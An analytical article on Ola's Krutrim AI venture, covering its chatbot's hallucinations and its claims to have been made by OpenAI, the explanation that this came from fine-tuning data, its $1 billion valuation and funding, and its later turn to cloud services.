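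*Bhavish Aggarwal's AI Chatbot is High on Hallucinations*, in Analytics India Magazine, reported that the chatbot mistook Assamese for Bengali, which has nearly the same script. It also mixed up Marathi and Hindi, both of which Aggarwal had named. The magazine found the same confusion in GPT-3.5, but Aggarwal had promised something better than the foreign models. The company also told users in a notice that Krutrim's "training data is limited", though it had claimed 20 times more Indic tokens than anyone else.

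CDO Magazine found that Krutrim's chatbot tended to avoid questions that named Prime Minister Narendra Modi or the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. Analytics India Magazine's *Ola's Krutrim Rolls Out Public Beta Access* noted that Google's Gemini was facing criticism in India that same week for an answer about Modi. This gave Krutrim an obvious commercial reason to be cautious.

The restrictions were still in place in January 2025. Bose asked the chatbot why India had slipped in a press freedom index under Modi and which criminal charges the home minister, Amit Shah, had been cleared of. Both times it replied that its knowledge of the topic was limited. When asked why Ola's electric scooters were catching fire, it recommended Ola's websites. The last refusal is the most awkward because it protected Aggarwal's other business rather than political or religious feelings.

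Krutrim apologised on X for the incorrect information on the day of the release and said the model would improve with feedback. Some faults disappeared quickly. In *Demystifying Krutrim AI*, a developer who blogs as nidhinkumar repeated the question about the 1983 World Cup and got the right answer. He also had programming questions fail and encountered server errors, but thought the product "a good start" for a beta. One corrected answer doesn't show that the model had improved in general, since a company can easily patch the answer to a question that has become famous.

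MySmartPrice gave the most favourable review, judging the chatbot "as good as its competitors" for tasks such as writing code, recipes and travel plans. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the screenshots, because a travel plan can be useful without being exactly right, unlike an answer about who won a cricket final.

Other critics wanted the product to succeed. Analytics India Magazine saw a "silver lining" in the beta label because it gave Krutrim time to fix the model before selling it to businesses. The magazine also urged the company to build datasets for the smaller languages. In DQIndia's *Navigating Krutrim's quandary*, Gaurav Sahay, a technology lawyer at Fox Mandal, said such faults were common early in development but users could lose trust in the company if they persisted. He recommended audits for bias and more varied training data.

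People were less forgiving because Krutrim had been valued at $1 billion a month earlier. The Morning Context's *Why is Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim behaving so oddly?* (2024) found the valuation as hard to understand as the chatbot's "confounding answers". Krutrim later conceded in *Say hello to Kruti* that the beta had been prone to hallucinations, which it called "industry errors".

### "Created by OpenAI"

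Krutrim's most damaging answer was that OpenAI had made it. Users posted screenshots of this reply, and in pictures described by Benzinga (2024) the chatbot called itself a GPT-3.5 model. Many concluded that Krutrim was a wrapper, and one user accused Ola of putting its own sticker on ChatGPT. Another thought the company had downloaded an open model and forgotten to fine-tune it. The two accusations are inconsistent, because OpenAI had never released GPT-3.5's weights for download.

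Pratik Desai, the founder of KissanAI, which makes a chatbot for farmers, suggested on X that if Krutrim had really built its model from scratch, it could replace the mentions of OpenAI in its dataset with its own name, or use DPO. DPO stands for direct preference optimization, which Krutrim's engineers also used for safety. In this case, they would train the model on pairs of answers in which the preferred one named Krutrim and the rejected one named OpenAI. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Ola's Krutrim is Showing OpenAI as its Creator* wrongly expanded the abbreviation as "Differential Privacy Optimization", and Bose repeated the error a year later.

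Krutrim thanked Desai and agreed with his approach. It said it had traced the problem to "a data leakage issue from one of the open-source datasets" used in fine-tuning. It didn't name the dataset.

The explanation is technically sound. Hiring people to write fine-tuning examples is expensive, so developers often use free collections of answers that ChatGPT generated. Some of those answers mention OpenAI. A model trained on enough of them learns that "OpenAI" is the likely answer when a user asks who made it. It has no separate record of its own history, so it will give that answer no matter who trained it.

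A small amount of text can have this effect. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced how two families of open models came to make statements about their own consciousness. Chatbots' stock denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pre-training text but common in the fine-tuning examples. For one family, those examples totaled about 0.6 billion tokens, against 4 trillion in pre-training. Šekrst studied small models and didn't test what they said about who built them, but a model's answer about its maker is also a statement about itself that fine-tuning can teach. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, argue that a model trained on another's output can absorb the other's identity along with its skills.

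Other models have also misidentified themselves, as Krutrim did. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked 27 models 77 questions about their identity, and seven misstated who they were or who had made them. The researchers then compared the models' writing on measures such as how often each part of speech appeared. Versions of the same model produced similar writing, but the models that misidentified themselves wrote differently from the ones they named, so the researchers concluded that they weren't copies. The method is rather crude, since fine-tuning can also change how a copied model writes.

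One of their examples is more persuasive than the statistics. When asked in Chinese, Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as a model from the Chinese company Baidu, though Google was very unlikely to be secretly reselling Baidu's product. The closest parallel to Krutrim is the Chinese company iFlytek's model Spark, which named OpenAI as its developer and referred a user to OpenAI's website for technical details. Like Krutrim, iFlytek blamed its training data.

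### What the answer does and doesn't prove

A carelessly built wrapper around ChatGPT would say that OpenAI had made it, and so would a model that Krutrim had trained itself and then fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. The screenshots therefore don't show which one Krutrim released. Benzinga reported a complaint that the chatbot's knowledge stopped where GPT-3.5's did, which is also consistent with both. ChatGPT used to tell users that its knowledge ended in September 2021, and a model fine-tuned on its answers could learn to say the same. The chatbot may even have got its date of October 2021 this way.

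The factual errors are evidence that Krutrim was not a GPT-3.5 wrapper, because a wrapper gives the answers of the model behind it, and GPT-3.5 would very probably have known who won the 1983 World Cup. Krutrim's strategy head, Ravi Jain, described the model more modestly than Aggarwal, who had talked of new mathematics. Jain said the team took "inspiration from all architectures that are open source", modified them for several languages and did all the pre-training itself, Firstpost reported. The dimensions of the weights released in 2025 fit that account. A former executive also told Outlook Business that the company was "structured like a model-training organisation", with teams that collected data and built models.

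None of this proves which model Krutrim's chatbot used in February 2024, because the company released the weights a year later. But there is no good evidence that the chatbot was a wrapper, and there is some evidence that it wasn't. Krutrim could have weakened the charge at once by publishing the model's design, but it still hadn't done so when the beta opened.

The company says it fine-tuned the chatbot on a public dataset without removing text that named another firm as the chatbot's maker, although a simple search for "OpenAI" would have found it. Nobody fixed the chatbot's answer about who made it either, though this is one of the first questions users ask any chatbot. Kallappa and colleagues list "Chat Bot Self-Identification" among the fine-tuning tasks, but don't say whether the team added it before or after the beta. If it came before, there were too few examples or they were outnumbered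 by the others.

Aggarwal had argued for an Indian model because American models carry an American view of the world, but his own model had apparently learned some of its answers from an American one. How much this mattered depends on how much of the fine-tuning data came from that model, which Krutrim hasn't disclosed.

The company's other, less helpful response was to program the chatbot not to discuss OpenAI or rival models such as Llama, as Analytics India Magazine found when it tested the beta in its first days. Such a block hides the symptom without changing what the model has learned, and it looks like concealment to a suspicious user.

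### The same answer a year later

In early 2025 the chatbot again said that a team of developers at OpenAI had built it, this time to a user named Chirag Gupta, according to Candid.Technology's *Is Krutrim good enough to lead India into the AI age?* The site's reporters then gave Krutrim two questions like those in business school entrance exams, and it failed both. ChatGPT solved the second, but the Chinese model DeepSeek also got it wrong. Telecomlive's *Ola's Krutrim faces fresh scrutiny* reported renewed doubts about the underlying technology.

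The recurrence is no stronger evidence that Krutrim was a wrapper than the original answer was, but it is harder to excuse, because the company had said a year earlier that it knew the cause. Either it hadn't removed all the text in question, or it had added more with new data. The second is quite possible, because ChatGPT's answers had by then spread widely across the web. Still, the problem was fixable. When Li and colleagues tested iFlytek's Spark after a similar incident, it named its maker correctly every time.

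Krutrim was accused of relabelling again in April 2025, when Aggarwal celebrated hosting Meta's Llama 4 models on Indian servers. Business Today's *'Entire offering is just a repackaging'* (2025) reported that the entrepreneur Aaditya Aanand had used those words to describe Krutrim. His complaint differed from the one about the chatbot because Aggarwal had openly credited the models to Meta. Aanand objected that hosting somebody else's free model was no achievement for a company with Krutrim's funding.

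## How Krutrim reached a $1 billion valuation and what became of its plans

Krutrim raised its first outside money in October 2023, two months before the launch, when it borrowed about $24 million from Matrix Partners India, a venture capital firm that had invested early in both Ola and Ola Electric. Manchanada's *Bhavish Aggarwal's AI startup raises $24 Mn debt from Matrix* reports, based on company filings, that the board resolved to issue 38,901 Series A and 196,761,099 Series B debentures at 10 rupees each. Together they were worth 1.968 billion rupees (about Rs 197 crore, a crore being 10 million). The Series A portion came to less than $5,000, and it is unclear why Krutrim split the issue.

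These were convertible debentures, which are loans that can later become shares. They suit very young companies because the founder and lender can put off agreeing on what the company is worth. When the loan converts, the lender receives a number of shares equal to the loan amount divided by a price per share, which is usually based on the company's next sale of shares. At a valuation of $1 billion, $24 million would convert into about 2.4% of the company. Lenders often negotiate a discount on the share price for lending early, and a 20% discount would raise the stake to about 3%.

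Manchanada expected Matrix to convert its investment into equity when Krutrim next sold shares, and Venture Intelligence's *Bhavish Aggarwal's AI startup Krutrim SI Designs raises $24-M from Matrix Partners* reports the same expectation. Neither gives a conversion price, so Matrix's eventual share of the company is unknown.

### What the $1 billion figure means

Krutrim (2024) announced on 26 January that it had closed its "first round of funding", raising $50 million in equity at a valuation of $1 billion. A valuation is the price investors paid per share multiplied by the total number of shares, including those that weren't sold.

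The company didn't specify whether the $1 billion valuation included the $50 million invested in the round. If it did, the investors bought 5% of Krutrim. If it didn't, Krutrim was worth $1.05 billion after the investment, and they bought about 4.8%.

Because the round was small, its price is also weak evidence of what the whole company would have sold for. Start-up investors usually receive preference shares, which entitle them to their money back before the founder gets anything from a sale. With that right, Krutrim's investors could have recovered their $50 million even if the company had later sold for $100 million, a tenth of its valuation. Krutrim hasn't published the terms, but investors with this protection have less reason to worry about a high valuation.

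Matrix also had good reason to back Aggarwal whatever it thought of the model. According to Ola Electric's *Red Herring Prospectus* (2024), Matrix's main fund had paid an average of 8.22 rupees a share for its stake in the scooter maker. Most of the other investment firms selling shares in the company's stock market listing had paid between 51 and 113 rupees. In the January announcement, Matrix's founder, Avnish Bajaj, praised Aggarwal's record at Ola and Ola Electric but offered no specific opinion of Krutrim's technology. Investors often back a young company because they trust its founder, but a price based on that trust is weak evidence of the product's quality. A bid from a firm with no ties to Aggarwal would have been more informative, but Krutrim announced none.

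Krutrim also had almost no revenue. The data provider TheKredible puts it at Rs 3.09 crore, about $370,000, for the year to March 2024, so the valuation was roughly 2,700 times revenue. TheKredible also lists a loss of Rs 2.84 crore but no expenses, which can't be right, so its figures may be unreliable. The public couldn't yet try the chatbot, but Aggarwal said the funding "validates the potential" of Krutrim's AI.

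### "First" and "fastest"

Krutrim announced that it was India's first AI unicorn, meaning a privately held start-up valued at $1 billion or more. Bloomberg Law's *Ola Founder's Krutrim Becomes First $1 Billion Indian AI Startup* (2024) repeated the claim, based on the company's blog post. Whether it is true depends on what counts as an AI company. Fractal, an Indian firm that sells analytics and AI services to businesses, had passed a $1 billion valuation in January 2022. Krutrim has a better claim to be the first Indian unicorn founded to build large language models.

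The company also called itself India's fastest unicorn. The announcement came 296 days after the company's registration on 5 April 2023. In a report for Japan's trade promotion agency, Sharma, Shaikh and colleagues wrote that Indian start-ups took about six years to become unicorns in 2023, down from 12 years in the period to 2010.

But Mensa Brands, which buys and runs consumer brands, had become a unicorn in November 2021, about six months after it started business. Krutrim was faster only if the count starts at its product launch in December 2023. Entrackr (2024) repeated the "fastest" claim without comparing any dates. It noted that only two other Indian start-ups, Zepto and InCred, had become unicorns since the beginning of 2023, so Krutrim stood out partly because new unicorns were rare.

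### How much money came in, and when

It is unclear whether the October debentures were part of the $50 million. TheKredible puts Krutrim's total funding at Rs 415.61 crore, almost exactly $50 million. If that total includes the debentures, only about $26 million was new money in January. But Vardhan, in *Ola Electric promoter pledges 2.43% stake to secure debt for Krutrim*, puts the total at about $75 million, roughly the sum of the two announced amounts. The higher figure seems more likely because Entrackr also listed the debt separately in January 2024, though those who give that figure may simply have added the two amounts.

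The date is uncertain too. Venture Intelligence's *Ola Electric's Bhavish Aggarwal pledges 5.88 Cr shares to raise debt* says Krutrim attracted about $74 million between July and October 2023, before the launch. That fits Manchanada's account, in which the company was in talks by August to raise $50–100 million. If the dates are right, the investors committed their money before Krutrim had finished training its model, so the valuation can't have been based on how well the model worked. However, a data provider may have dated the whole amount to when the first part arrived.

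Krutrim named Matrix "and others" as the investors. The Federal's *Top deals of Jan 26- Feb 1*, citing the data firm PrivateCircle, names only Matrix. Venture Intelligence and Vardhan also name the family of Arun Sarin, a former chief executive of Vodafone. The Sarin family was also selling Ola Electric shares in the 2024 listing, so both of Krutrim's known backers already had money in another of Aggarwal's companies.

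A filing that listed the new shares, their price and their buyers would settle most of this. TheKredible noted that Krutrim had not yet filed the relevant documents and that the valuation was "as per the company". None of the later reports on Krutrim's funding cites such a filing.

### Aggarwal's own money

Whichever total is right, it was small for a company that planned to build models, data centres and chips. In February 2025 Aggarwal announced an investment of Rs 2,000 crore (about $230 million) in Krutrim, at least three times what outsiders had put in. Outlook Business reported that the money came from his family office, the firm that manages his wealth. According to Verdict, he pledged another Rs 10,000 crore ($1.14 billion) by 2026. Outlook Business found in January 2026 that this second sum had not yet arrived and that Krutrim had raised no outside equity since the $50 million. Vardhan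 mentions reports that Krutrim was in talks over a further $300 million, which the company denied.

Aggarwal also used his shares in Ola Electric, the scooter maker, to borrow for Krutrim. In December 2024 and March 2025 he promised lenders not to sell a total of 107.1 million shares, or 2.43% of the company. In September 2025 he replaced those promises with a pledge, which lets the lenders take and sell the shares if the borrower defaults. The lenders were funds run by Avendus, InCred and India Credit Opportunities.

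The arrangement tied Krutrim's finances to the price of a scooter company's shares. It also shows that the $1 billion valuation was of little use as security. The lenders wanted collateral they could sell on a stock exchange, and few lenders would accept a young company's unlisted shares in any case.

### The assistant, the models and the staff

Aggarwal had promised a single multimodal model, Krutrim Pro, by March 2024. In February 2025, the company instead released separate models, Chitrarth 1 for images and Dhwani 1 for speech, both built on its first language model. Aggarwal also promised a supercomputer in partnership with Nvidia by March 2025 and said it would become India's largest by the end of that year. Krutrim didn't mention the supercomputer when it reported its progress in May 2026.

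The chatbot's successor, Kruti, appeared in June 2025. It could book cabs, order food, pay bills and do research in 13 Indian languages, and it ran on Krutrim-2 and open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim Launches Agentic AI Assistant Kruti*. In its launch post, Krutrim called it "India's first true AI assistant". Former employees told Outlook Business that the team had rushed to build it in about a month in mid-2024, a year before its release, but that Aggarwal then seemed to lose interest.

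By 13 December 2025, Google's app store showed more than 100,000 downloads of Krutrim's app. ChatGPT had over 110 million users in India in September 2025. Downloads and users are different measures, and the store rounds its figures down, but neither point comes close to explaining the gap.

Kruti lasted about ten months. On 16 April, Chaubey (2026) reported in *Ola Krutrim AI Assistant 'Kruti' Goes Offline Across Platforms, Raises Concerns* that it had disappeared from the app stores and the web. Visitors who tried to reach it through Ola saw a notice that it was under maintenance and would return soon, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's AI Bet Hits Another Snag as Kruti Goes Offline*.

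Krutrim laid off nearly 200 employees in three rounds between June and September 2025. Many of them worked on the linguistics team, which shrank from about 600 people to 400, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Ola Krutrim Cuts 50 More Jobs*. Those who left in September included transcribers of Bengali, Malayalam and Punjabi, who produced the language data on which Aggarwal's case for an Indian model depended.

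About a dozen senior managers also left. Several had worked at Intel for many years, including Rajesh Jayaram, who worked on hardware and stayed about a year. A former cloud executive told Outlook Business that Amazon's cloud service had taken about 25 years to reach its current standard, and that Aggarwal wanted something similar in six months. Others described abrupt changes of direction. In early 2025, for example, Aggarwal asked teams that had been training models to build a search product like that of the American company Perplexity. Former employees may be harsh about a company, but the departures and abandoned products fit their account.

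The chip was due in 2025. By January 2026 it had been delayed because much of the team had quit, and the company later confirmed that it had paused chip design in late 2025. Krutrim may also have stopped building language models. Angel One's *Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim Realigns Strategy Towards AI Cloud Services in FY26* (2026) says it paused this work too, but Krutrim's own announcement mentions only chips. In September 2025 Vardhan had said the company was working on Krutrim 3, its largest model yet. The announcement eight months later doesn't mention it or any other language model. Angel One's report is believable, given that the assistant is gone and the linguistics team was reduced by a third.

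### The turn to cloud services

Krutrim presented the change as a success. In a press release of 5 May 2026, published by Analytics Insight as *Krutrim Announces Strategic Pivot to AI Cloud Services* (2026), it described itself as a focused provider of cloud services, renting computing power to other businesses. It said revenue had tripled to about Rs 300 crore (some $32 million) in the year to March 2026. It also reported its first annual profit, with a margin of over 10%, which implies at least Rs 30 crore. The company said it no longer needed outside money, "including from its founder". Rediff's *How Krutrim Became India's First AI Unicorn* (2026) repeated much of the press release as news, so it doesn't independently confirm the figures.

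Even if the figures are accurate, about 90% of Krutrim's revenue in the year to March 2025 came from Ola companies, which leaves roughly Rs 10 crore from everyone else. Sales to Ola are real revenue, but Aggarwal has influence over both the buyer and the seller, so they are poor evidence that anyone else wants the service or would pay the same price.

In its release, Krutrim said it now had more than 25 large outside customers, including banks and telecom companies, and had committed most of its GPU capacity to them. It didn't name them or say how much they had paid. Outlook Business had found no significant outside customers in January 2026, with three months left in the financial year. Both accounts can be true if the customers signed up late or spent little at first. In that case, Ola companies probably still provided most of the year's revenue.

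The profit also came partly from lower spending, since Krutrim had halted chip design and probably model training. The company didn't make clear whether its figures include Krutrim Data Centre, the business for which Aggarwal pledged his shares. If they don't, they may leave out the interest on the loans secured by those shares.

Krutrim still calls its cloud "full-stack" and says it operates "without external dependencies", though it relies on foreign GPUs and has paused work on its own chips.

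Job cuts continued after the announcement. In July, HRKatha's *Krutrim reportedly cuts 20–25 jobs in second round of layoffs* (2026) relayed an Economic Times report that the company had dismissed 20 to 25 people in product and engineering, after earlier cuts in sales and business operations. Krutrim didn't confirm the number and said it regularly reviews its structure.

Krutrim's $1 billion valuation dates from January 2024, and no outside investor is known to have set a new one since. It is about 31 times the company's revenue for the year to March 2026 and, if the margin was close to 10%, about 300 times its profit. That is high for a company that rents out computing power, unless it keeps growing very fast.

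Sarvam, the start-up behind OpenHathi, became a unicorn in June 2026. It raised $234 million, the first part of a planned $300 million round, from investors including the IT services company HCLTech, according to VCCircle's *Sarvam AI joins unicorn club with $234 mn cheque from HCL Tech* (2026). Ghosh (2026), in *Made In India AI Startup Sarvam Becomes Unicorn After Funding By HCL*, puts the valuation at $1.5 billion. If that includes the new money, the investors bought almost 16% of the company, about three times the share that Krutrim sold. Sarvam's valuation is therefore backed by considerably more money, but like Krutrim's, it reflects investors' expectations rather than the quality of the models.
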